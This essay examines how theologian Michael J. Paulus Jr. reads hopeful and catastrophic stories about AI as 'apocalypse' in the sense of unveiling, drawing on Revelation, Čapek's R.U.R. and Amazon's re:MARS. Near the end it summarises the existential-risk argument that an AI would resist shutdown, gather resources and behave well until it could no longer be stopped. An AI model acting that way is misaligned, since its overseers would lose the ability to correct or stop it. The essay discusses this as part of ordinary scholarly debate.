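# Michael J. Paulus Jr. on apocalypse as unveiling: how he reads AI utopias and AI doom

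## Who is Michael Paulus, and what does he mean by "apocalypse"?

Michael J. Paulus Jr. is an American librarian and theologian who writes about artificial intelligence and Christian hope. He argues that an "apocalypse" is first of all the uncovering of something hidden, and that the word only later came to mean a worldwide catastrophe. He uses this idea to interpret stories about AI, both those that end in paradise and those that end in ruin. His model is the book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, also known as the Apocalypse of John.

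Paulus began studying apocalyptic literature some twenty years before his first book on AI, while he was working on the Dead Sea Scrolls Project and studying for a divinity degree at Princeton Theological Seminary, according to AI and Faith's *A Conversation in Faith with Michael Paulus*. He then trained as a librarian, ran the archives at Whitman College in Washington State, and in 2011 became dean of the library at Seattle Pacific University, a Christian university founded by Free Methodists. He also has a doctorate in ministry with an emphasis on science and technology, according to Creighton University's *Creighton names new University librarian*. The profile *Michael J. Paulus* lists him as an adviser to AI and Faith, a group that brings people from different religious traditions into debates on AI ethics, which he joined in April 2018. He is now University Librarian at Creighton, a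 Jesuit university in Nebraska, which has also named him the first executive director of its Institute for Adaptive Intelligence. Creighton planned to launch the institute in the autumn of 2026.

He has three books on the subject. *AI, Faith, and the Future* (2022), which he edited with his colleague Michael Langford, collects essays by Seattle Pacific faculty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination: Artificial Agency and Human Hope* (2023) is a monograph that he sent to the publisher before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as he recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*. *Hope in the Library* (2026) is about what libraries can do in a society full of AI. Its ideas still include the apocalyptic imagination, according to *Interview with Author Michael Paulus on Hope in the Library* (Hays, 2026).

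The fullest openly available account of his argument is *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (2022), subtitled "The Ends of Artificial Agency", the Weter Lecture he gave at Seattle Pacific on 12 April that year. It shares a main title with his 2023 book, and in *Lecture on AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination* Paulus described it as part of that larger project. The two abstracts are nearly identical until the final clause. In the lecture's abstract, he hopes to discover how artificial agency, the capacity of made systems to act with some independence of their makers, "may participate in new creation". New creation is the Christian hope that God will transform the existing world, a process that began with the resurrection of Jesus. In the book's abstract, which accompanies its *Introduction* (2023), artificial agency "may help us create a better world". The plainer wording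 probably reflects a wider audience rather than a change of mind, since a year after the book came out Paulus again wrote, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*, that AI may take part in new creation.

### Two senses of one word

Paulus explains the ambiguity with two reference works. In *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, a post on the religion site Patheos, he finds that Wikipedia associates "apocalyptic" with the end of the world. The Oxford English Dictionary first relates the word to the Revelation of St John, then gives a general sense, "revelatory, prophetic". Cataclysm appears only further down, in draft additions from March 2008.

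In the lecture Paulus turns this into a broad and a narrow definition. Broadly, an apocalypse is any uncovering of something hidden, and an apocalyptic imagination is open to such disclosures, whether through texts, images or events. Narrowly, it is the end of life as we know it, a sense that arose because the most popular apocalypses concern the end of the world. Paulus thinks most talk connecting AI with the apocalypse has used the narrow sense, and he would like to recover the richer, broad one.

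His own usage is more specific than either. For him, the apocalyptic imagination is an interpretation of reality that uncovers "deeper dimensions of knowledge, space, time, and agency". Each of the four joins the divine to the human: God's knowledge to ours, heaven to earth, eternity to time, and God's action to human action. Revelation has examples of all four. John sees things he could not have found out for himself. The throne of God moves from heaven to earth. A city from the end of the story is already coming down in chapter 3. Ordinary people in seven provincial towns take part in something God is doing, through patience and good works. John is also told to write what he sees in a scroll, and Paulus cites the biblical scholar John J. Collins's remark that apocalyptic literature is a "scribal phenomenon".

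In Paulus's definition, the uncovering is supposed to "reveal and realize a new and hopeful view of the world", so hope is part of the definition before he has examined any text or machine. A vision that revealed a terrible truth and offered no way forward would still be an apocalypse in his broad sense, but it would not be an example of what he calls the apocalyptic imagination.

### Resistance to empire

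Paulus draws on Anathea Portier-Young, a biblical scholar at Duke University, to explain why hope belongs to the genre. Her *Apocalypse against Empire* (2011) reads the first Jewish apocalypses, among them the book of Daniel, as a literature of resistance to rule like that of the Seleucid emperor Antiochus IV, who in 167 BCE set out to eradicate traditional Jewish religious practice by force. In the visions, a terrorised people found assurance that empires are temporary, an account of history to set against their rulers', and encouragement to act on it. Paulus takes from her the idea of apocalypse as a way of seeing past a power that presents itself as permanent.

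He also gives a more popular explanation, which holds up less well. In the Patheos post on the dictionaries, he writes that when "the emperor is reading your mail", you might write in coded imagery. Portier-Young's visionaries do not sound like people writing in code. They belonged to Judea's elite and "did not hide", according to a passage of hers quoted in *Apocalypse against Empire, by Anathea E. Portier-Young* (2011), a blog notice of her book. Their habit of writing under ancient names was not a disguise. The explanation does not fit Revelation especially well either. Most commentators date that book to the reign of Domitian, 81 to 96 CE, and Paulus says in a note to the lecture that most scholars see no systematic persecution behind it. Some of the churches John addresses were complacent, or complicit in what Rome was doing. These readers needed to see something they had stopped noticing,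 which fits the idea of unveiling better than that of a code.

Scholars have also questioned the link between apocalypse and empire. In a review that PaleoJudaica excerpted in *Review of Portier-Young, Apocalypse Against Empire* (2012), Drew Strait asked whether the apocalypses target only empire, and suspected that conflicts among Jews had also fed the anxiety behind them. *Who is still afraid of the big bad Apocalypse?* (2026), a conference paper, poses a harder challenge. It compares recent Christian theology with Indigenous and post-colonial writing and finds that the apocalyptic position of Western religion is itself a colonial standpoint. Paulus has some defence in *Technological Epiphanies*, another Patheos post, where he sets Afrofuturism and Indigenous futures beside Daniel and Revelation as sources of hope. But he also describes a "deformed apocalyptic imagination" at work in the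 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which concedes that the genre does not inherently resist domination and that its effect depends on who is reading it, and against whom.

### A future that has already started

The specifically Christian part of the argument comes from N. T. Wright, a New Testament scholar. Jewish apocalypses looked forward to a transformation of the world. On Wright's account, the earliest Christians took the resurrection of Jesus to be both a very strange event within the present world and the founding event of God's new one. On this view, the new creation has begun, overlaps with the old, and changes it from within.

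Much of what Paulus later says about technology depends on this. If God were going to replace the old world entirely, nothing people build now could have a place in the new one. Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, drew that conclusion about cities. Paulus instead agrees with commentators such as Brian Blount, who holds that the old remains "a constituent part of the new".

David deSilva reads the plot of Revelation in a similar way, calling its movement "not entirely linear". Babylon falls before New Jerusalem arrives, but John mentions New Jerusalem's descent in chapter 3, long before he describes the city in chapter 21, and Babylon's fall is announced before the scene in which it happens. DeSilva treats the two cities as alternative ways of organising human society, which John sets side by side. In the lecture, Paulus goes further and finds both cities in each of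 the towns John addressed. He had reached a similar conclusion in his 2018 blog post *A Tale of Three Cities, Part II*, drawing on Augustine, who held that every earthly city also signifies the heavenly one.

DeSilva's "not entirely" matters because, although the two cities stand side by side, the story still has an order in which one of them comes to an end.

### What John sees in the two cities

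In Revelation, Babylon is Rome. Rome used the architecture of its cities to proclaim its prosperity, peace and power, and Paulus reads John as exposing what lay behind each claim. The prosperity depended on exploiting workers. The peace required killing and enslaving people to secure territory, stabilise economies and remove anyone in the way, which is why John describes the city as drunk on blood. The power was supposed to last for ever but would not. John calls the deception that kept the nations from seeing this "sorcery". Paulus then extends the criticism to any imperial system that seduces people with material comforts, suppresses opposition and values its own survival above all else.

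Heaven celebrates when Babylon falls, but there is also grief, and not only among those who had profited. In the text, musicians, craftsmen at work, millers grinding grain, and weddings will no longer be heard in the city. Paulus dwells on this passage, which makes the story more than a simple tale of good and evil. He sees these as good things that were entangled in a bad system and "will need a new city".

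New Jerusalem comes down from heaven to earth as a cube about 1,500 miles on each side, built of precious earthly materials. It has no temple, because God lives in it, and suffering and death are gone. A river runs down the middle of the street and waters a tree whose leaves heal the nations. The rulers of the earth bring "the glory and the honor of the nations" into the city. Ancient cities depended on trades such as metalworking, glassmaking and weaving, so Paulus finds it "easy to imagine" that these gifts include some technology.

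"Imagine" is the right verb because the step from the glory of the nations to their technology is an inference. That inference works best if New Jerusalem is more or less a physical place. Blount, whom Paulus cites, calls the city tangible and measurable, but Paulus called the language figurative in the 2018 post. Biblical scholars also disagree about whether the city is a place or a picture of God's people. Psephizo's *Is the New Jerusalem a place—or a people?* cites R. H. Gundry's essay on "People as Place" and finds good reasons in the text for moving from the people to the place. If Gundry's side were entirely right, it would be much harder to argue that the city contains tools.

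### Who or what does the uncovering?

In all of this, a sacred text does the uncovering. Paulus also says that stories about technology, and technology itself, can uncover things, and he moves among the three with little warning.

In *Automation and Apocalypse* (2022), his chapter in the book he edited with Langford, Paulus treats stories as apocalyptic in the sense that they reveal something. He finds that Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which automation leaves people nearly obsolete, reveals the value of human work, and that the philosopher John Danaher's case for a utopia without work reveals what such a world would lose. His last example is the closing vision of Revelation.

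In *The Information Revelation*, also on Patheos, Paulus treats technology as revelatory. He draws on Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, who holds that information technologies are changing how human beings understand themselves, much as Copernicus and Darwin did. Paulus connects this to a Christian tradition, from Basil of Caesarea to Francis Bacon, that treated science and technology as sources of revelation. He concludes that we should expect information technology to reveal things too, even to theologians. By 2019, he was calling the information revolution an "information revelation" in a presentation also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*.

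Paulus makes this shift in a single sentence of the lecture, where he calls AI agents "apocalyptic figures" of our technological society, just like the robots in Karel Čapek's 1921 play. He uses the same term for stage characters and working software. The chapter titles in the 2023 book move in the same direction, from "The Apocalypse" to "Technological Apocalypses" and then "Our Information Apocalypse".

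Paulus's broad definition of apocalypse covers scripture, novels and machines, but the reasons for believing what each reveals are different. A Christian may trust Revelation as a disclosure of what God intends, and no finding about software bears directly on that. A novel shows what its author noticed or feared in their society, but an author who is perceptive about factories can be quite wrong about robots. Claims about what a machine reveals can be checked. For example, Paulus has a robot vacuum cleaner whose sensors turn the layout of his house into data, and anyone who wants to know what that reveals about privacy can find out where the data goes.

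The Gospel Coalition's *Are You Ready for the AI Apocalypse?* starts from the same Greek word but keeps mostly to the technology. It treats AI as a mirror in which people discover, when a machine produces more than they can, how far they had tied their worth to being productive. This use of the idea is tidier than Paulus's and asks less of the reader, but it lacks the standard that the two cities give Paulus for judging what he sees.

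### Does the older meaning remove the catastrophe?

Defining "apocalypse" as "uncovering" does not remove the violence from it. The word describes how something comes to light, whether the news is good or bad. The first sense in the Oxford English Dictionary, which Paulus uses to correct Wikipedia, refers to the Book of Revelation, in which God destroys a great city. In his 2018 post, Paulus wrote that the forces of evil are "uncovered and conquered", and that New Jerusalem appears after God "has annihilated all evil". In his lecture, some technologies are destroyed with Babylon. DeSilva fairly points out that John urges only non-violent resistance, but this concerns what readers should do, and the visions themselves are still violent.

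Paulus concedes part of this in his Patheos post on the dictionaries, where he discusses the film *After the Dark*. In the film, a teacher explains that the Greek word means uncovering what you couldn't see before, "a way out of the dark". Paulus points out that this last phrase is a gloss and not part of the etymology, but he defends it as a true account of how apocalyptic literature first worked. This historical argument is much better than the one from word origins, and its strength depends on scholarship like Portier-Young's.

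The older meaning of "apocalypse" can change what a reader asks about a catastrophe. In Revelation, Babylon's fall is a judgement on a particular order, and John explains the reasons for it to people who still have time to turn away from that order. Someone who knows only the modern sense of the word will ask how the end comes and how soon, while Paulus asks what was false about the thing that is ending. The same disaster can raise both questions, but answering Paulus's doesn't tell us how or when the end will come.

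## What do hopeful stories about AI reveal, on his reading?

Paulus thinks many visions of AI, both hopeful and frightening, come from the apocalyptic tradition he writes about. He takes this claim from Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology and wrote *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In a note to the lecture, Paulus quotes Geraci's statement that such visions "come directly from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic theology". He doesn't argue for the claim himself, though he relies on it. The lecture's abstract starts from the premise that visions of AI often draw on Christian apocalyptic stories, and he treats this as a reason to go back to the originals.

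### A heaven made of computers

Geraci studied popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found in them the structure of Revelation, 1 Corinthians and the Jewish apocalypses 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. The ancient writers saw a world in the grip of evil and expected God to bring a new one, whose inhabitants would have glorified bodies. According to Geraci and Robinson's (2019) summary in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware, and feel alienated in it because biological brains learn slowly and then die. In their new world, machine intelligence spreads across the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire", and humans join it by uploading their minds into machines. Geraci also finds a counterpart to Christ's thousand-year reign on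 earth before New Jerusalem, in the idea that technology first creates an earthly paradise and biological life gives way only later.

Kurzweil calls the turning point the singularity, when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and irreversible. The idea is older than his books. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled discussing with John von Neumann how technology was accelerating towards some "essential singularity" in human history. In the 1960s Irving John Good argued that a machine that beat humans at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could in turn build a better one. Kurzweil turned this into a general law that evolution speeds up because each stage uses what the previous stage produced. He divides the history of the cosmos into six epochs and puts the singularity at the end of the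 fifth. In the sixth, intelligence reorganises matter until the universe becomes intelligent. Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares this scheme with the end-times predictions of popular evangelical writers.

Geraci and Kurzweil both spoke to the Associated Press reporter Krysta Fauria for *AI apocalypse?* (2025). Geraci described the modern version as early Christianity in which you "slide out God" and put in some cosmic law of science that leads to the same glorious future. He was surprised mainly by how common such talk had become, and pointed out that executives now have "a financial incentive" to say that human-level AI is close. Kurzweil still expected people to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. When asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes, and explained that his view of the future affected how he lived and what he tried to do.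 The physicist Max Tegmark told Fauria that the scientific case for merging with machines was no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

Paulus's lecture doesn't use the word "singularity" or mention Kurzweil. He comes closest to the subject when he reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was "startled by the optimism" of colleagues who expected human-like AI within thirty years. He had already given a talk, *Our Technological Past and Future* (2015), at a conference on transhumanism and the church. According to AI and Faith, the label "transhumanist" doesn't resonate with him, though he is "bullish" about AI's benefits. If he discusses the singularity at more length, it is most likely in "Technological Apocalypses", chapter 4 of his 2023 book, which is not openly available.

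### Amazon's golden age

The hopeful story Paulus examines most closely is a much less exotic one, told at re:MARS, Amazon's first public event on machine learning, automation, robotics and space, held in Las Vegas in 2019. "We're at the beginning of a golden age of AI," Jeff Bezos said in the announcement. On stage, a senior executive called AI one of the most powerful tools humans had ever created, with the promise of "conquering the most daunting challenges, like exploring space or curing cancer". The programme also included gambling, robot battles and a fireside chat in which Bezos talked about big business bets and the *Star Trek* computer that had inspired Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. An employee who attended said the event "makes you dream for the future".

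The technologies on show were recommendation systems, software for predicting deliveries, warehouse robots, delivery drones and new abilities for Alexa. Paulus lists the promises and the products but does not remark on how far apart they are. The speakers talked about cancer and outer space, while most of the exhibits would help people buy things and help Amazon deliver them.

He thinks Las Vegas is a good place for such an event for several reasons. Electricity and entertainment technology have done much to shape this "aggressively modern" city. Visitors spend their time in huge, maze-like interiors cut off from day and night, and they take on "a new role" for the benefit of the house. In *Hope and Longing in Las Vegas* (2021), a Patheos post, he adds surveillance, the machine gun and nuclear weapons to the technologies behind the city. He also reads Hunter S. Thompson's 1971 book on Las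 Vegas as a portrait of people serving machinery that extracts money from them. The gambling theme also fits the work of Jacques Ellul, who compared a person in technological society to a slot-machine token, which starts the operation without taking part in it.

Paulus describes these promises but leaves readers to infer much of what they reveal about the people who find them attractive. Alexa appeals to a wish for ease, especially once it can anticipate what a customer will ask. The talk of conquest appeals to a wish for mastery. A cure for cancer or a way off the planet appeals to a wish to escape the limits of a human life. Kurzweil appeals to the same wish, but he promises a far greater escape.

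Paulus shares some of these wishes. In a Patheos post on utopias, he objects to Nicholas Carr's remark that he wants technology to give him tools for enjoying the world as it is. Paulus replies that everybody wants a better world, or should. But he also teaches Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a utopia in which science extends human power over nature, alongside Michel Foucault's account of prisons, factories and schools as systems of surveillance. He agrees with Ursula K. Le Guin that every utopia in literature contains a dystopia, so when he reads one, he looks for the people who would be worse off in it.

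### Who designs the future, and who is managed by it?

Geraci's work is less helpful here. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali criticised it for missing the history and politics of race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism in their introduction. Paulus's choice of Amazon at least brings in the politics of labour.

When the pandemic came, Amazon cancelled re:MARS 2020. Facing unprecedented demand, it nearly doubled its workforce to do what its machines couldn't. In the abstract of a conference paper, also called *Hope and Longing in Las Vegas* (2021), Paulus calls this period a "global stress test" of the expectations on display at re:MARS. In the lecture, he describes how some of them failed. Amazon was using automated systems to manage employees from hiring to firing, and Paulus cites a 2021 *New York Times* investigation which found that these systems had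 "burned through workers", fired some people by mistake, delayed benefits and made it harder for staff to communicate with the company.

Amazon set an earnings record in 2020. The day after Bezos flew into space in one of his own rockets, the company opened a virtual conference for Alexa developers. Its executives spoke from the Spheres, Amazon's glass buildings in a downtown Seattle that the pandemic had emptied. They talked about making AI assistants a "natural" part of people's lives. Paulus asks where humans will fit as homes and cities become "a new Eden optimized by and for AI".

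In this story, executives describe the future while software manages the workers who keep current operations running. Customers get the convenience but have no say in the design. Soon afterwards in the lecture, Paulus describes Babylon as a city whose prosperity depended on exploited workers. The parallel with Amazon is easy to draw, though he never calls Amazon Babylon.

The contrast depends partly on how he defines AI. He uses the term for any automated data processing, so a system that could cure cancer and one that delays somebody's benefits are both AI. On a narrower definition, Amazon could reply that its bad personnel software has no bearing on the technology it was celebrating in Las Vegas. Paulus's definition works better here because it stops a company from counting only its successes as AI. It works less well when he suggests that AI may be remembered as one of the most abused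 technologies of the pandemic, since his main example is one employer's personnel system. His stress test is also weak evidence about what later robots can do, since it shows only that Amazon needed people in 2020 for work its robots couldn't do.

### Three futures of work

The treatment of Amazon's workers raises the question of whether a good future would include jobs at all. Paulus addresses this in "Automation and Apocalypse", his 2022 chapter comparing three visions of work. The first is Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*. In the chapter's abstract, Paulus notes that the novel presents human work as valuable but expresses doubt that people can preserve it against automation.

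The second vision is the opposite of the first. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher welcomes the end of work. According to the book's description on Literal's *John Danaher* page, he argues that work makes most people miserable, so we should hasten its end and spend our time inventing games and exploring virtual worlds. Paulus considers both the losses in such a world and what might replace work.

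The third is the end of Revelation, which he uses to ask how work and automation may take part in the transformation of the world. According to AI and Faith's *Book Review on AI, Faith, and the Future* (2022), this leads Paulus to think of the future as something that is coming towards us and can change the present, whereas an ordinary forecast treats it as a product of what came before.

An earlier Patheos post gives some of the theology behind this. Dorothy L. Sayers, writing during the Second World War, wanted people to ask of their work "is it good?" rather than "will it pay?", because she believed that human beings were created to work. Miroslav Volf starts instead from the new creation and values work for what it contributes to that. The post also discusses Karel Čapek's play about robots, in which a factory director hopes to free everybody from labour. Another character complains that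 this sounds "too much like paradise" and that there was some virtue in work and fatigue.

Danaher could answer that this is easier to believe for people who like their jobs. Amazon's warehouses are good evidence for his side, since he would be glad to see the end of a system that "burned through workers." Paulus could reply with Revelation's lament for Babylon, where the craftsmen's work is one of the good things caught up in a bad system. On that view, people should reform the system and keep the work. To persuade Danaher, though, Paulus would have to say which warehouse jobs would be worth keeping in a just city, and why a person who could live well without one should want one.

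### From one showcase to a whole society

Paulus says Las Vegas reveals much about "our technological society", and he uses re:MARS the same way. But a company plans a showcase to impress people. The speakers at re:MARS were selling something, and nobody had chosen them to represent the public's hopes.

He has already come across this problem in writing about the city. His 2021 Patheos post quotes a local writer who says there are two cities called Las Vegas, "one is ours and one is theirs". Another says the idea that Las Vegas is shallow and hollow is a fiction, and finds the real city inspiring. Anyone whose hopes for AI have nothing to do with Alexa, such as a deaf student who wants better captions, could make a similar complaint.

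Still, advertising is decent evidence of what sellers think buyers want, and Amazon has tested its guesses on a great many customers. Its size also helps the argument about power. Brad Stone, whose history of the company Paulus cites, says that Amazon had become "a referendum on society" even before the pandemic. Paulus can show that many people work under Amazon's systems or have its devices at home without showing that everyone shares Bezos's dreams. But to support the claim about desire, he would need to hear from people who weren't on the stage.

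### Does a shared plot prove descent?

Geraci and Robinson write that the claims of Moravec and Kurzweil "borrow their structure" from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Even a close resemblance doesn't prove borrowing. Anyone who is afraid of dying and thinks the world is badly arranged might imagine a better world and a body that lasts without drawing on Revelation.

The same resemblance can also suggest different sources. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman traces these hopes to theosis, the Christian idea that humans can become God or godlike. He follows the idea through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil, and thinks the futurists draw on it "whether wittingly or unwittingly". Unwitting borrowing is possible but very hard to tell apart from coincidence.

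Better evidence would show how the ideas travelled. The historian David Noble, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Apocalyptic AI*, made a claim of this kind when he insisted that technology and religion had "evolved together", and that he meant it "literally and historically". Cole-Turner's weaker suggestion, that centuries of religion may have produced a permanently discontented culture that expects a radically different future, is easier to accept. Someone who grew up in that culture could take the mechanism of the singularity from Good and the excitement about it from a much older source.

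The case for descent is weakest for the hopeful story that Paulus discusses most. The promises at re:MARS did not include uploaded minds or a corrupt world that had to pass away, and the phrase "golden age" goes back to Greek poetry. Many other hopes for AI are like this. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts the defeat of most diseases and an end to poverty for billions of people, he is hoping for what doctors and reformers have long wanted.

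Tracing a hope to religion also wouldn't show that it is mistaken. Kurzweil could have taken all his hopes from the Bible and still be right about 2045. Tegmark's objection is more useful because it concerns the evidence.

Paulus doesn't need to show historical descent, only enough resemblance to make a comparison worthwhile. But he and Geraci disagree about what the original story is. Geraci's pattern ends with minds leaving biological life behind, whereas in Paulus's reading of Revelation the city comes down to earth and the old world remains part of the new. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld had already noted that advocates of a digital afterlife were at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence. If Paulus is right about Revelation, Kurzweil's heaven resembles a version of Christian hope that Paulus rejects.

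## What do stories of AI catastrophe reveal, and how does he treat existential risk?

Paulus begins his lecture with a story of catastrophe, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (short for "Rossum's Universal Robots"), in which a factory makes artificial workers so that people won't have to work. With nothing to do, people stop creating things and eventually stop having children, and then the robots rise up and destroy them. The play opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", which comes from *robota*, the Czech word for a serf's forced labour, as John Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*.

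### The robot and the factory

Paulus calls the robot "an apocalyptic figure of the modern industrial age", meaning that it let audiences see something about the factories around them. Čapek thought people had become captives of mass production, which they could not control. He admitted that the "terrible machinery must not stop", because thousands of people depended on it for a living, even though it destroyed thousands of other lives. He concluded that a product of the human brain had "at last escaped from the control of human hands". In Paulus's account, the whole system of production has escaped, and the robots represent it on stage.

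The play supports this reading well. Jordan points out that its human characters are doomed before any robot rebels. They can no longer reproduce, and in a world where worth depends on output, they have already lost to robots who do the work of "two and a half men". Čapek felt that critics, including George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, paid too much attention to the robots. According to the online guide *RUR*, he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

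But the lecture leaves out the robots' leader, Radius. Helena, who pities the robots and hopes to prove that they are people's equals, has put Radius in the library so that he can read everything. A scientist at the factory has given him the largest brain in the world. Radius tells Helena that he wants no master and would like to "be master over others". Reading the robot only as a symbol of the factory misses this part of the play, which is the closest to present fears about AI because a well-meaning person makes a machine more capable without knowing what it will want.

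The Czech writer Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, blames the disaster on a "messianic" wish to remake the world. Domin, the factory's director, sincerely wants to end the slavery of work, while Alquist, an engineer, would sooner lay one brick than make grandiose plans. Klíma thinks Čapek sided with Alquist. This reading supports Paulus's criticism of Amazon's golden age, but it is awkward for his own hopes. According to Klíma, Čapek believed that people "need no saviours or redeemers", and in Čapek's novel *The Factory of the Absolute* everyone believes they have found the true god and goes to war over it. Paulus could answer that God brings New Jerusalem, while John asks his readers only for patience and good works, which are close to the modest work Alquist prefers.

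### A film that leaves its audience frightened

Paulus uses *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 2018 documentary about AI, as his example of the apocalyptic imagination going wrong. He goes through it almost scene by scene in his Patheos post on the dictionaries. It opens with the creature's line to its maker in *Frankenstein*, "I am your master". Soon a Terminator's foot crushes a human skull, and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, apologises. The film mentions some benefits, such as self-driving cars and better diagnoses, but quickly returns to lost jobs, class war, killer robots and AI's eventual dominance of the universe. Many of the most frightening images come from old films that viewers will have known for years.

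Paulus then objects that the film "slips" from discussing things people do with AI, such as spreading disinformation on Facebook, into treating AI as a godlike force that is more intelligent and powerful than we are and has purposes of its own. Near the end, Elon Musk describes an immortal dictator nobody could escape and says that people must merge with AI or fall behind. The last shot shows customers in a coffee shop looking trustingly at their computers.

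Paulus quotes a review of the film by Lauren deLisa Coleman, who thought the film-makers were aiming for "paralysis by fear" and argued that a social movement needs a specific cultural narrative before it can take hold. He agrees. In his view, the film presents "familiar images of terror" and leaves its audience in a "narrative vacuum", with no sense of how people might still affect the outcome.

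Paulus's strongest point is his objection to the film's slide from people misusing AI to an AI pursuing its own ends. These are different problems with different remedies, and Facebook's failures are poor evidence that a machine could take over the world. But a takeover could still be possible even if the film argues for it badly, and Paulus doesn't look for a better argument. He is also a little unfair about the vacuum. The film's closing words describe AI as a multi-billion-dollar industry "with almost no regulations", which gives viewers at least a hint of what they might demand. Whether fear paralyses people is an empirical question that a film review can't settle.

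### Three warnings and a vacuum cleaner

Paulus's lecture also includes warnings from Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. He takes them from a 2019 book by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In 2014 Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. Gates agreed with Musk and couldn't understand why some people were not concerned. Mitchell, who was startled by the optimists, found the warnings just as puzzling, because AI had made progress in some narrow areas but was "nowhere close" to human general intelligence. Paulus reports her view without arguing for or against the warnings himself.

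He turns instead to his robot vacuum cleaner. Robots are now real, he says, and most are "mostly harmless". His vacuum upsets his dog, learns to avoid the dog's messes, and may pass its data about his house to the manufacturer and others. It cannot conclude that the dog makes too much work for it and "should be eliminated to optimize its own performance". If it ever did, Paulus says, he would bet on the dog. As in his reading of Čapek, he then moves from the robot to the factory, discussing the AI that runs the factory where the vacuum was made and Kate Crawford's description of AI as a "massive industrial formation".

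The joke about the dog contains more of the case for worrying about existential risk than Paulus seems to notice. A vacuum that got rid of a dog to keep the floor clean would be pursuing an ordinary goal, without any hatred of dogs, and the dog would be in its way. People who worry that AI could cause extinction mostly have something like this in mind, with humanity in place of the dog. Paulus isn't worried because his vacuum, with its "current technology stack", is too weak and too stupid. That is true of one appliance in 2022, but it gives no reason to expect a far more capable machine to leave the dog alone.

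The lecture mentions one story from recent fiction in which a mad scientist uses autonomous weapons to destroy human civilisation. Paulus takes it to show that the problem of war remains, and his interest is again in what people do with machines.

In his 2024 essay, Paulus addresses predictions of doom more directly, though only in a sentence. He wants people to avoid both "utopian optimism (AI will save us!)" and "dystopian pessimism (AI will destroy us!)" so that they can deal with biased data, surveillance, exploitation, stolen attention and the "outsourcing of human agency". These are all real problems, but he treats two predictions as moods, and many people who warn about AI make neither prediction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. Ord may be wrong, but his estimate is much less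 certain than "AI will destroy us!", and a risk of that size would surely belong on Paulus's list.

### The argument he leaves out

Ord, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are among the best-known writers on how people might lose control of AI. They argue, roughly, that people may build a machine that is better than humans at most intellectual work, including improving machines. People will give it goals, or train it in ways that produce goals, without managing to specify everything they care about. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable machine would have reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown, even if its only goal were to make paperclips. It would also have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it, a possibility that Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Critics can dispute several steps of this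 argument, for instance whether such machines would have stable goals, or whether intelligence would give them so much power.

Paulus doesn't attack the idea of existential risk in the lecture, the Patheos post or the 2024 essay, and none of them mentions Bostrom, Ord or Yudkowsky. It is unclear whether the 2023 book does. Its contents list suggests two likely places, the introduction ("Imagined and Real AI") and the chapter "Technological Apocalypses", but neither is openly available in full. The introduction's abstract mentions only "technological hopes and fears".

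Paulus comes closest to addressing existential risk when he says in the lecture that the autonomous systems people create, from cities to AI, often become oppressive and "require regular human interventions" to correct them. Bostrom would agree that intervention is needed, but he worries about a machine clever enough to prevent it. Paulus's remark assumes that people will still be able to intervene.

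*A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, by a Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering, shows that a theologian can engage directly with Ord and Bostrom. The priest argues that Christian doctrine took shape when nobody could imagine humanity destroying itself, so theologians must now ask whether God would bring history to its proper end if we did. He refuses to assume that God would, or to treat the last day as a "safety net". A reader who had left the Catholic Church objected that, according to the creeds, Christ will return to judge the living as well as the dead, which implies that somebody will still be alive. Paulus's hope raises the same difficulty. If New Jerusalem is certain to arrive among living people, human extinction can't come first, and no discovery about AI could change that. But if its arrival depends partly on what people do, the size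 of the risk matters greatly, and Paulus needs some way to judge it.

The judgement Paulus borrowed from Mitchell is now seven years old. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and models have improved a great deal since the report. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they don't cover everything Mitchell meant by general intelligence, but "nowhere close" is no longer a fair description. Warnings now also come from AI researchers, which Hawking, Musk and Gates were not. In March 2023 leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It asked AI labs to stop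 training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That request is specific, so Paulus's complaint about a narrative vacuum doesn't apply to it.

### Does a religious shape count against a forecast?

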